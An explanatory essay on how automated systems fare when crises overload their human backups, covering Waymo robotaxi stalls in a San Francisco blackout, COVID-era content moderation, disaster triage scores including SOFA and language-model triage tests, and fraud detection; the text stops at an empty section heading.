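Waymo runs driverless taxis in San Francisco and other cities. The company designs its cars to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it can go. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the assistants answer specific questions but don't drive the cars, and the car's software can reject their advice.

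On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) described the day in a January filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), one of the two state agencies that regulate robotaxis.

Some traffic lights were dark by noon. Waymo wrote that its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours, but Lightsource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* dates the first complaint to the city about a stalled Waymo to around 2:30 PM, at an intersection where the light was out. At about 3 PM, the company began to bring cars back to their depot, though it did so because its own buildings had lost power.

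At about 5 PM, requests for confirmation rose far above usual, and the assistants took longer to answer. Waymo does not explain why the rise came five hours after the first lights failed, though it was getting dark by then. Some cars waited at dark intersections for an answer, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 PM the company suspended its service and hurried to park the cars or call them in.

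In Mayor Daniel Lurie's account, reported in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), he heard that Waymos were blocking emergency vehicles and asked the company's chief executive by phone to get the cars off the road immediately. Neither account gives the time of the call, so it is unclear whether Waymo would have stopped when it did without it. Waymo resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

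The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, counts at least three cars that hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

Waymo has a telephone line for emergency workers who need a car moved, and that line also had a queue. Dispatchers called it 31 times, and emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes at least once, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo attributed the slow answers to the same surge in requests from its cars. Remote operators also sometimes cannot move a stalled car, so firefighters have to do it, according to Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy fire chief, in KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*

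### How many cars stopped

Waymo's filing lists 1,593 "stoppage events" in the blackout area between noon and 11 PM. The CPUC defines these as stops of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. Only 829 Waymo cars were in the area at any point in those hours, an average of about 1.9 stops per car, so some must have stopped more than once. Two accounts appear to have mistaken stops for cars. SFCTA writes that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), a republished New York Times article, reports that nearly 1,600 cars froze for at least two minutes. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, correctly describes the figure as stoppages.

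The count of 1,593 stops is a poor measure of the harm. It may be too high, because Waymo notes that it includes stops for heavy traffic, for other drivers' erratic behaviour and behind other stationary vehicles. It also counts a two-hour stop the same as a two-minute one, and Waymo gave no durations when the CPUC asked for them. There is no figure for an ordinary Saturday to compare it with. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company's representative first refused to give even the total, citing trade secrets.

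According to the filing, more than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, so someone had to retrieve the car in at most 63 cases. SFCTA's count is "at least 63". A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company's own crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that emergency workers moved two more. These counts include some cars that had parked out of the way of traffic. Most of the cars that stopped were therefore in working order and needed an answer or a clear road.

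### One cause, many requests

Asking a person is a sensible rule when cars get confused at different times and for different reasons. If 1,000 cars each ask for help once every 100 minutes on average, they make about 10 requests a minute. If the requests are independent, the number would exceed 20 in only about one minute in 600, usually by one or two requests, and the 20 assistants in the earlier example would catch up almost at once. An operator with a year of records from ordinary days would have reason to think that 20 assistants are plenty.

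Then the power fails, and each car sends a request every 33 minutes instead of every 100. The change is modest for any single car, but 30 requests now arrive every minute until the power returns or the cars leave. Because the requests have a shared cause, they are no longer spread out.

A company that assumes cars need help independently of one another will also expect to need less than twice as many assistants when it doubles its fleet, because random ups and downs in requests partly cancel out. But when one event leaves many cars needing help at once, the requests don't cancel out, and doubling the fleet doubles the surge. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any one time for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. The company has not published the figure for December. If 70 had been on duty then and all of them had worked only on the blackout, there would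 have been one for every 12 cars in the area, but cars in other cities needed help too.

The rule that cars send confirmation requests also dated from Waymo's early deployment. Waymo's statement *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published in the days after the blackout, explains that the company introduced the requests out of caution and that they had worked well in smaller outages. With more cars on the road, the same rule produces more requests from each dark street.

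The event that causes a surge in requests can also make it harder for people to respond. In San Francisco, the blackout hit the depots as well as the traffic lights, and the resulting traffic jams got in the way of anyone sent to fetch a car. Something similar probably happened in the hospitals, where the virus that made more patients set off alerts also left nurses with less time to answer those alerts.

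Finally, stopped cars cause other cars to stop. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in pictures of the blackout. Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that an assistant may have to free one car before another can move, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. Smith also speculates that poor methods for sorting and assigning requests could compound delays beyond what a staff shortage would cause. Even if only one request in ten leads to another, from a car stuck behind the first, arrivals in the example rise from 30 to about 33 a minute, and the backlog after half an hour grows from 300 to about 400.

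### Caution or bad management

Waymo says that on that Saturday its cars crossed more than 7,000 intersections where the traffic lights were out, and that those that stopped to request help did so as a precaution, as the company had intended. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune that the stoppages were an "operational management failure", because the company could not help so many cars at once. They did not look to him like a software failure in the cars.

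Both accounts describe a backlog of requests. The 7,000 crossings are evidence about how well the cars drive, which Koopman was not criticising. They are also weaker evidence than they look, because a car that waited ten minutes for permission and then crossed safely would presumably count as a success. If all 1,593 stops had been at dark lights, a little under a quarter of the crossings would have involved a long wait. The real share must be lower, because many of the stops had other causes, but Waymo has not published it.

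When a single car can't determine how to proceed, standing still is often the safest thing for the car and its passenger. That argument for caution doesn't hold when hundreds of cars follow the same rule in the same streets while ambulances are trying to get through. Koopman asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

A car can also wait out of the way of traffic. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven companies from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, notes that several often design their cars to reach a "minimal risk condition", typically by pulling over, if an assistant doesn't respond in time. Some of Waymo's cars stayed at the intersection instead. Smith has argued for years that the industry's standard should set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition. Smith thinks a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs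 in a lower category of automation. If the waiting cars had been at the kerb, the backlog would have done little more than delay passengers. Software determines what a car does while it waits, so Koopman may have placed too little blame on the software.

The evidence on planning favours Koopman. Waymo described the blackout to the CPUC as a novel challenge, and its scale was unusual, but people had foreseen the problem. In late 2024, a federal advisory committee recommended emergency plans and scenario exercises for automated transport. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, had also called for planning that covers overwhelmed remote assistants, lost communications and cars blocking roads.

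The right time for Waymo to stop is harder to determine. Koopman says it should have stopped as soon as the cars began to have trouble. Waymo suspended service about 55 minutes after the surge, long enough for the backlog in the example to reach 550. But stopping has drawbacks too. Fortune describes a resident who needed a ride to the airport because the blackout had closed the train station. Cars that stop taking passengers also still have to drive through the same dark intersections to a depot, or find somewhere to park. By 3 PM the company knew that its own buildings had lost power, and that would have been a good time to start moving cars out of the area.

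Waymo has not released a minute-by-minute count of requests, which would show when the trouble became visible. Withholding such data is normal for the industry, and all seven companies refused to tell Senator Markey's office how often their assistants step in.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo told the CPUC that a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights now triggers an internal alert. The company can also mark a region as blacked out and send that information to its cars. At the March hearing, Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, said that cars with this information don't need to contact an assistant at dark lights. The company also described a triage system for urgent problems and more training for the staff of its emergency line. It declined to say how many cars each assistant covers, or when it would have more capacity.

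Most of these changes reduce the number of requests rather than add people to answer them. This is reasonable when requests share a cause, because much of the answer is the same for each. A single message that the power is out across a district can replace hundreds of separate checks. In the example, cutting arrivals from 30 to 15 a minute removes the backlog without adding assistants.

Reducing the number of confirmation requests also removes a human check. Some of those confirmations may have prevented a bad crossing, and Waymo has not said how often an assistant told a car to wait. By August 2026 Koopman was worried that the cars asked for help too rarely, and he says in The Star that they often do not recognise that they are in trouble. A company that shortens the queue by making its cars ask less often needs to know that it is removing only the needless requests. The people who answer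 also make mistakes. According to Senator Markey's office, federal investigators found that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant.

### The Fourth of July

More than 100,000 people came to the San Francisco waterfront on 4 July 2026 to watch fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge. Waymo had prepared by sending an employee to the city's emergency operations centre, restricting where riders could call a car and having a team ready to take manual control of stuck cars.

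The centre still received reports of stalled Waymos more than two hours before the show. Several had run out of battery, and tow trucks could not get through traffic that included other stalled robotaxis, according to Mission Local's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026). It took two hours to clear the cars. Some drivers were stuck behind Waymos for more than three hours. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) reports that more than 30 Waymos blocked the only parking area for the show. In it, Sam Gebler, the president of the firefighters' union, describes seeing lines of Waymos in which the first car can't handle the situation and all the others stop behind it.

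This time the known shortage was of tow trucks that could reach the cars, but there may have been others. Many people nearby lost their mobile phone service, and Koopman explains in ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) that a car without a connection cannot get help. He adds that a few dozen assistants cannot free 100 cars at the same time. Waymo has not published a count of that night's requests, so outsiders cannot check whether either problem mattered. In a letter quoted in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), Lurie cites reports that the manual overrides meant for emergency workers did not work as designed.

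Waymo's December fix, made after the blackout, could do little here because it was specific to dead traffic lights and did not address low batteries or blocked roads. Both events overwhelmed the fallback because many cars needed help at once.

Waymo's share of the blame for the gridlock is uncertain. Barmann (2026), in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*, notes that more people came than expected, many in their own cars. Uber told the city's supervisors that at 9 PM two thirds of its drivers in the Presidio, the park beside the bridge, were moving at 10 miles an hour or less, and it blamed Waymos for obstructing a few key roads. Uber competes with Waymo, and its figures show that there was gridlock but don't show who caused it. Waymo confirmed that some cars ran out of power but did not confirm how many. Rafael Mandelman, the president of the Board of Supervisors, considered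 the stalled cars only one of several things that went wrong.

A large crowd is a weak excuse, whatever Waymo's share of the blame. Matthew Raifman, who researches autonomous vehicles at the University of California, Berkeley, told The New York Times (republished in The Star) that tens of thousands of people gathering for a marathon or a festival is a normal weekend in a big city. According to KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?*, the city kept robotaxis out of the area for its next big waterfront event, an October air show.

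### When the crisis removes the people

A backlog can also grow without extra requests. If the 20 assistants in the example drop to 5 while the usual 10 requests a minute still arrive, the queue grows by 5 a minute, or 7,200 a day. There is no surge to wait out, so the queue keeps growing until the people come back or someone changes the rules.

In March 2020, Facebook sent its content reviewers home and YouTube had far fewer reviewers than usual. YouTube changed its rules to let software remove more videos without a human check. YouTube reported that users appealed fewer than 3% of removals and won half of those appeals, so it reversed fewer than 1.5% of removals. The share of wrong removals was probably higher, because not everyone who loses a video unfairly will appeal.

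The software had moved part of the reviewers' work from before the decision to after it. Before, a reviewer would have looked at a doubtful video before it came down. Now the person who had posted it had to notice the removal, object and wait. If they did not object, nobody reviewed the video. This keeps the review queue short, partly because some people with a good case never object.

Some work did not get done. Facebook, for example, acted on less material about suicide and self-injury. With fewer reviewers, software wrongly removed some posts, and others were missed because software could not take over the work. A total for all removals would hide these missed posts.

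Waymo made a choice much like YouTube's when it allowed its cars to cross dark intersections without asking a person first, but its mistakes can be harder to undo. YouTube could restore a wrongly removed video, while a car that enters an intersection at the wrong moment may hit someone before anyone can correct it. Michigan's pause falls somewhere in between, because the hospital could turn its alerts back on at any time, though that would be too late for a patient who had needed one during the pause.

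## Triage tools when care is scarce

When a hospital has too few staff, beds or ventilators, somebody has to choose who gets them. Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. Emergency departments do it every day, often with the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a scale from 1, for someone who needs life-saving treatment immediately, to 5, for someone who may need only an examination. On an ordinary day, a wrong level can make somebody wait too long, but everyone eventually sees a doctor. In a disaster, there may be more critical patients than the staff can treat in time, so the aim changes from treating everyone in a sensible order to saving as many people as possible.

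Overtriage means ranking a patient as more urgent than they are, and undertriage means ranking a patient as less urgent than they are. On an ordinary day overtriage usually does less harm, so health services accept a lot of it. *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation of the new national trauma team* reports that under Sweden's old national criteria, 107 of 150 calls for a full trauma team (71%) were for patients without severe injuries. It reports undertriage of 4.8%, because 50 of the 1,037 patients who did not get a full team had severe injuries. But only 93 patients had severe injuries in all, so those 50 were 54% of the patients who needed a full team. Comparing triage tools therefore requires checking which group of patients each percentage is a share of.

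### Thirty places for forty critical patients

Suppose 200 people arrive at a hospital after a disaster, and 40 of them are critical. The hospital has 30 places and fills them at random from the people whom a triage tool flags. If the tool flags more people than there are places, then

critical patients treated = places × PPV

If there are enough places for everyone flagged, then

critical patients treated = critical patients × sensitivity

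| | Cautious tool | Selective tool |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 10% |
| Critical patients flagged | 36 | 30 |
| Other patients flagged | 48 | 16 |
| PPV | 43% | 65% |
| Critical patients treated, 30 places | 13 | 20 |
| Critical patients treated, 100 places | 36 | 30 |

With 30 places, the cautious tool does worse even though it finds more of the critical patients. Its false alarms take 17 of the places, against 10 for the selective tool. With 100 places nobody competes, and the tool that finds more people wins. The two draw level at 70 places. (With no tool at all, 30 places filled at random would go to 6 critical patients.)

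Balanced accuracy, a common summary measure, barely reflects the difference between the two tools. It is the average of sensitivity and the share of non-cases that a tool correctly leaves unflagged. The cautious tool scores 80% and the selective one 82.5%, yet with 30 places the selective tool gets 50% more critical patients treated.

Real doctors would re-examine the flagged patients, if they had time, rather than fill places at random. Even so, overtriage does seem to cause deaths in practice. *Management of mass casualty incidents*, a clinical guideline, describes how patients wrongly classed as critical use up resources that others need more, and cites a reported link between triage errors in both directions and deaths among the critically injured. This link doesn't prove that the errors cause the deaths, since the most chaotic incidents may produce more of both.

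### A fixed rule after a train crash

START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment) is a widely used disaster triage tool that involves no learning from data. Its rule is simple enough to apply in about a minute. Anyone who can walk gets a green tag, for minor injuries. The responder checks whether the others are breathing and opens the airway of anyone who isn't. Anyone who still doesn't breathe gets a black tag. People get a red tag, for immediate treatment, if they start breathing only after their airway is opened, breathe more than 30 times a minute, have poor circulation or cannot follow a simple command. Everyone else gets a yellow tag and can wait.

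Kahn and colleagues compared START tags with what later happened to the victims of a train crash in California. *A Qualitative Assessment of Studies Evaluating the Classification Accuracy of Personnel*, a review, reports that START gave a red tag to everyone who should have had one, but put a substantial number of others in too urgent a category. No colour met the researchers' target of 90% for both sensitivity and specificity.

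The 100% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it probably comes from only two people. Its 95% interval, 16% to 100%, matches two successes in two attempts. The number of victims is also uncertain. That review gives 265, while *Accuracy of Triage Systems in Disasters and Mass Casualty Incidents* gives 148 injured.

START can also err in the other direction, by missing urgent patients. The second review describes a test by Bhalla and colleagues on 100 US trauma patients. START gave a red tag to only 13.8% of those who needed one, which is consistent with 4 of 29. Undertriage was 33% and overtriage 12%. These patients were not victims of a single disaster, and the result depends heavily on how the researchers decide afterwards who should have been tagged red. Still, START missed 25 of 29 urgent patients in this test and none of perhaps two in another, so planners have no settled error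 rate to rely on.

### Organ-failure scores in US rationing plans

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, US hospitals and states revised their crisis standards of care, the plans for deciding who gets intensive care when there isn't enough. Many of these plans used the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score. *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality* cites a survey in which 20 of 26 ventilator policies used it. SOFA gives 0 to 4 points for the failure of each of six organ systems, including the lungs, kidneys and liver, for a total of 0 to 24. A group of specialists devised it in 1994 to describe patients with sepsis. Like START, SOFA is a rule written by people, but it was still subject to distribution shift because the plans applied it to a different disease and for a different purpose.

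The plans grouped scores into tiers, with lower scores given higher priority. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) describes three influential versions. A patient with a score of 8 would have been in the first tier under Maryland's system but the second under Pennsylvania's and New York's.

Raschke and colleagues tested the SOFA score on 675 COVID-19 patients who went on ventilators in 18 US intensive care units between March and August 2020. According to NEJM Journal Watch, they used the worst values from the 48 hours before ventilation, which is about when a rationing committee would have to decide who gets a ventilator. Healio's *SOFA score inadequate for triaging critically ill patients with COVID-19* (2021) reports that SOFA predicted death or discharge to hospice with an AUROC of 0.59, compared with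 0.66 for age alone.

Those numbers translate directly into lives. Imagine that two such patients compete for each ventilator, and that a share p of all patients would survive with one. If the hospital always chooses the patient with the better score, then

share of ventilators that save someone = p² + 2p(1 − p) × AUROC

The first part covers pairs in which both would survive, and the second covers pairs in which only one would. Healio's figure for deaths and hospice discharges, nearly 60%, implies a p of about 40%. At 40%, tossing a coin saves 40 people per 100 ventilators, SOFA saves about 44 and choosing the younger patient saves about 48. Journal Watch puts deaths and hospice discharges at nearly three quarters, which changes the three numbers to about 25, 28 and 31. SOFA was better than chance, but not by enough to justify much confidence in any single choice.

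SOFA probably did worse than age because COVID-19 mostly attacked one organ system. *Development and Internal Validation of a New Prognostic Model*, summarising Raschke's work, reports that even critical cases mainly involved lung failure. Everyone who needs a ventilator has failing lungs, so the points for lungs hardly separate one patient from another, and the points for other organs added little. The same paper cites a cohort of 15,112 patients at 86 US centres in which SOFA again did worse than age.

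One Detroit hospital got a very different result. *Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score and Mortality Prediction* reports an AUROC of 0.883 among 320 COVID-19 patients with severe breathing trouble. But only 111 of them went on a ventilator. The score may have done well by separating patients who needed a ventilator from those who didn't, which is easier than ranking patients who all need one.

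Ranking by age would have been more accurate, but a plan that openly puts the young first faces objections that a plan based on a blood test does not. *COVID-19 Time of Intubation Mortality Evaluation (C-TIME)* describes a clinical alternative, a score built specifically for COVID-19 patients at the moment they need a ventilator. But researchers can build a score for a new disease only after many people have had it, and the plans had to be ready before then.

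### The same score with a different meaning

Miller and colleagues tested whether a given SOFA score predicts the same risk of death for Black and white patients, using 111,885 intensive care stays at 118 US hospitals from 2014 and 2015. Both groups had a median score of 4. But among stays in the first tier of the Pennsylvania system, 3.8% of white patients died, compared with 2.7% of Black patients. SOFA overestimated the risk for Black patients, so a plan that treats equal scores as equal risks would give some of them too low a priority.

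The kidney points are one probable cause. They depend on creatinine, a substance in the blood that is higher on average in Black patients than in white patients with equally good kidneys. Black patients were less likely to die than white patients with the same kidney score. Age is probably another cause, since the Black patients were almost eight years younger on average and SOFA does not include age. When Miller and colleagues adjusted for age, other illnesses and diagnosis, the difference shrank but did not disappear. Death rates also differed in the second tier of the Pennsylvania system (12.4% for white patients and 10.9% for Black patients), but not clearly in the other middle tiers of the three systems.

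*Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* covers 2,320 patients in the Yale New Haven hospitals. Black patients, but not Hispanic patients, had higher odds than white patients of scoring 6 or more, which is high enough to drop a patient out of the first tier in Pennsylvania's triage system. Some of the Black patients may have been sicker, and comparing scores can't determine whether they were.

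A more complex statistical model doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. *The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems* cites a study of 166,751 intensive care patients in which both SOFA and APACHE IVa, a regression model with 145 variables, overpredicted deaths among Black and Hispanic patients.

Hospitals rarely had to act on these tiers. *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* covers 22 Midwestern hospitals from March 2020 to March 2022. Some added intensive care beds, but none activated crisis standards or ran out of ventilators. Idaho did activate its crisis standards statewide in September 2021. Activation allows hospitals to ration care, but it does not show that they used SOFA scores to decide who got a ventilator.

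The evidence about SOFA is more trustworthy because hospitals rarely rationed care. They treated people with high scores, so researchers could see who survived with treatment. If hospitals had refused these patients ventilators, many would have died, and the score would have looked accurate.

### Suspected COVID-19 in England

Before the pandemic, British researchers had prepared a study of emergency triage for pandemic influenza, ready to be activated when needed. *Characterisation of 22445 patients attending UK emergency departments with suspected COVID-19 infection* describes how it became the PRIEST study of COVID-19. According to *Derivation and validation of a clinical severity score for acutely ill adults*, the researchers recorded symptoms and routine measurements at emergency departments, followed the patients for 30 days, and used their outcomes to build a triage score. The PRIEST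 score is therefore a learned tool, although it takes the form of a points table that any health worker can use.

A triage score developed using data from patients with the right disease may not work as well in another setting. *External validation of triage tools for adults with suspected COVID-19* tested triage tools, including PRIEST, in South Africa, where 3.45% of emergency patients with suspected COVID-19 died or needed organ support, compared with 22.1% in the UK. A tool with the same error rates as the cautious one above would have a PPV of 46% at the UK rate and 10% at the South African rate.

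The researchers who ran the test suggest that telephone triage explains some of this gap. In the UK, people with mild symptoms could ring for advice, and many may never have gone to hospital. South Africa had no equivalent service, and 91.9% of the South African patients needed no extra oxygen on arrival, compared with 68.4% in the British study. Most of the South African patients also fell ill later in the pandemic, when the disease killed a smaller share of people. A phone line can therefore change how well a triage tool works at the hospital, and so could a surge that overwhelms the phone line.

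Telephone advice is harder to assess, because people who stay at home may leave no hospital record. In *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19*, Marincowitz, Stone and colleagues (2022) therefore linked the general practice, hospital and death records of 40,261 adults who contacted the NHS 111 advice line in Yorkshire between March and June 2020. If the service advised self-care and the caller then died at home, the study would count that as undertriage, whereas a study of hospital patients would miss the death.

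### Language models on paper and on real records

Since 2025, many researchers have tested large language models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on triage. The easiest test to run uses vignettes, short written descriptions of invented patients. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares three models on respiratory cases. Each model gave 150 answers, 50 of them about high-risk cases.

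| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the reference level | 77.3% | 70.7% | 63.3% |
| Undertriage | 4.7% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Overtriage | 5.3% | 6.7% | 7.3% |
| Undertriage in high-risk cases | 8% | 16% | 22% |

The first three rows do not add up to 100%, mainly because the study also accepted some near matches. The models differed much more in undertriage than in overtriage. Higher undertriage in high-risk cases is partly expected, because a patient near the top of the scale can hardly be ranked too high. But a delay can kill these patients, and Grok 4.1 ranked more than one in five of them too low.

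Real patient records are harder to triage. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* gave seven models the records of 39,375 patients from a university hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece, and compared the models' ESI levels with those that 25 emergency physicians had assigned at the time. The two best models, DeepSeek v3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, chose the same level as the physician for 61.7% of patients. Their weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more than small ones, was about 0.47, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5 Instant did poorly on every measure. All seven models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

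These figures measure agreement with doctors, so a model was marked down when it was right about a patient and the doctor was wrong. *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (2026) makes the same point about the triage levels nurses assign, which vary from nurse to nurse. People also make mistakes in tests where the correct answer is known. In the simulated disasters of *Factors affecting the accuracy of prehospital triage application and prehospital scene time*, emergency responders gave 83.6% of casualties the correct priority, overtriaged 12.6% and undertriaged 3.7%. Accuracy also varies with training, so whether a model beats people at triage depends on which people it is compared with. In a randomised study in Qatar, summarised in the review that covers the train crash, doctors and nurses with extra training got 90% of written and computer-based cases right,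 while those without it got 70%.

Vignettes and records share a weakness in that they supply facts a nurse would have to ask for in live triage. *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2025) came closer to live triage by using recorded conversations from real triage in South Korea. *ELICITED* (2026) makes the model ask the questions, using cases based on hospital records. It also tests whether a model's stated confidence can be used to detect severe undertriage, defined as giving ESI 4 or 5 to a patient recorded as 1 or 2. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident when they made this error, which could help a hospital decide which cases to pass to a nurse. Other models showed no such drop in confidence.

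No patient's care depended on the answers in these tests. The tests also score patients one at a time, and none asks a model to allocate 30 places among 200 people, so they provide little evidence of how the models would perform when care is scarce. *Syn-STARTS* (2025) is closer to the subject because it generates artificial mass-casualty cases to test whether language models can apply START. But a few lines of ordinary code could apply START, and it is harder to get the information the rule requires, such as whether a person under rubble is breathing.

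### Robots and medics in a staged disaster

DARPA, the US military's research agency, set up the Triage Challenge, in which teams sent drones and ground robots through staged disasters to find casualties and assess them from a distance. Actors wore make-up to simulate injuries and sensors that recorded their real heart and breathing rates (Pamplin, 2026, *DARPA Triage Challenge*). The final took place in Texas in November 2026. Its scenario was a tornado at an open-air market with 54 casualties, some of them trapped in collapsed buildings and cellars (Violante, 2026, *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*).

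RoboScout, a University of Maryland team with drones and three robot dogs, won the $1.5 million grand prize for working with human medics. But a different team, DART, won the tests for finding casualties, rapid triage and assessing injuries, which were three of the four tests of single skills, according to DARPA.

In the grand prize event, the medics entered five minutes after the robots and could use what the robots had found. According to DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage*, half of the score depended on how quickly and accurately the machines located and classified casualties, 30% on choosing whom to evacuate, including who should leave in the first vehicles, and only 20% on how many severely injured people the medics treated before those people "died". The evacuation choice is a version of the problem of 30 places. The score compares the teams with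 one another, not with medics working without robots, so it cannot show how many lives the robots would save.

At the previous year's event, two teams' rankings changed considerably with the conditions. DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events* reports that DART came first on a course modelled on a plane crash and fourth on one modelled on a night ambush. UAS-DTU came sixth on the plane crash course and second on the ambush course, one point behind the winner.

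A separate contest used the records of more than 6,000 trauma patients to test how well learned models could predict who would soon need a life-saving treatment, such as a blood transfusion. According to DARPA's *Tackling Complex Data*, the organisers deliberately added noise and removed some sensor readings, as might happen in the field. By Pamplin's count, five of the nine teams passed 70% balanced accuracy at predicting the need for blood products from vital signs alone, and none passed 80%. With fuller health records, one team passed 80%. These results don't show how useful a model would be when care is scarce, because balanced accuracy hardly distinguished the two tools in the example.

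The organisers evidently saw this gap. DARPA's *Predicting the Future of Trauma Care* describes a new task for the 2026 final that required models to adjust their recommendations to the medical resources available. The team Disruptors won the $1 million prize for overall performance on this and two other tasks.

### Should the score decide?

Another DARPA programme, In the Moment, aims to develop algorithms that people trust to make decisions independently in situations such as battlefield triage, according to DARPA's *When Should Machines Decide?* (2024). Kitware, a contractor on the programme, says in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* that the second phase, which began in April 2025, is working towards delegating decisions without a person supervising each one.

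There is a reasonable case for this. If staff have no time to question a score, the score is in practice the decision, and calling it advice obscures who is responsible. People can debate a fixed rule before the crisis, when they have time. A rule also spares exhausted staff from choosing between patients and can prevent favouritism. In the Moment measures how far a medic would favour casualties from their own unit, or those not to blame for what happened.

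But the programme responds to such differences by matching the algorithm to the person. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* (McVay, de Visser and colleagues) reports an experiment with 64 military medical staff. The participants trusted an algorithm somewhat more when its choices resembled their own (a correlation of about 0.2), and in 85% of forced choices they preferred to delegate to the matched algorithm over an unmatched one. Both options were algorithms, so the result doesn't show that participants would rather delegate than decide for themselves. Trust also doesn't show that more patients would survive, since a medic who favours their own unit may trust an algorithm because it shares that bias.

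The case against relying on a score alone to decide who gets care rests largely on evidence like that on SOFA. Raschke and colleagues concluded that SOFA was too inaccurate for rationing ventilators, and staff who followed it automatically would also have repeated its errors about Black patients. *ELICITED* recommends having a way to pass a case to a person when the risk or uncertainty is high. That is sound advice if someone is free to take the case, but this is least likely in a crisis, as with the sepsis alerts and the stalled taxis.

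Much of the disagreement is about how long a useful check takes. The cautious tool flagged 84 people for 30 places. Suppose a doctor can dismiss half of the false alarms, and none of the true ones, by looking at each person for three minutes. That leaves 60 people for the 30 places, and 18 critical patients get treatment instead of 13. The checks take a little over four hours of a doctor's time. Ten free doctors could finish in 25 minutes, which would probably make the check worthwhile. If only one doctor were free, some patients would die before the checks were finished, and the power to overrule the tool would do little good.

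If the tool ranks patients instead of only flagging them, doctors can save time by checking only those near the cut-off for the available places, since a second look at anyone else is unlikely to change who gets one. This works only when the ranking is fairly accurate. SOFA had an AUROC of 0.59 for ventilated COVID-19 patients. At that level, patients near the cut-off hardly differ from the rest, and the choice of patients would be little better than a lottery, whether the score decided alone or a doctor checked the borderline cases.

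## Fraud detection when honest people behave unusually

Banks and benefit offices use software to flag payments and claims that may be fraudulent. Much of it looks for unusual behaviour, which is a useful sign of fraud as long as honest people keep to their habits. In the spring of 2020, honest people had to change their habits. People who had always shopped in person began to buy online, and millions lost their jobs and applied for benefits. Meanwhile, governments paid out large sums under new rules, and criminals tried to steal the money.

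### How a detector learns what is normal

Developers commonly build fraud detectors in two ways, and a bank may combine them. In the first, developers train a model on past payments that investigators have marked as fraudulent or honest, and the model learns which amounts, times, places and recipients tend to go with fraud. In the second, the software keeps a profile of each customer's usual payments and scores every new payment by how far it departs from the profile. This method needs no examples of fraud, but it works only if a sudden change of habits often means somebody else has the card.

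In a crisis, both honest customers and criminals change their behavior. A pensioner's first online grocery order, placed at midnight, differs sharply from their usual spending, but in April 2020 it was probably genuine. This is concept shift, because the same unusual payment has become weaker evidence of fraud. When criminals change their methods, a model trained on old frauds has no examples of the new ones. Retraining takes time because a bank often learns of a fraud only when the customer spots it on a statement.

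The table gives invented figures for a bank that handles a million payments a day.

| | Ordinary day | Honest customers change | Criminals change | Both change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| of which flagged | 800 | 800 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| of which missed | 200 | 200 | 800 | 800 |
| Honest payments flagged | 3,996 | 11,988 | 3,992 | 11,976 |
| Alerts in all | 4,796 | 12,788 | 5,192 | 13,176 |
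| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| PPV | 17% | 6% | 23% | 9% |

When only the criminals change their behavior, the share of alerts that prove right (the positive predictive value, or PPV) rises, even though the bank misses four times as many frauds. A manager who judged the detector by its PPV would think it had improved. When honest customers change their behavior too, staff have nearly three times as many alerts to check, the bank still misses 800 frauds, and moving the threshold can't fix both problems.

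### What banks reported in 2020

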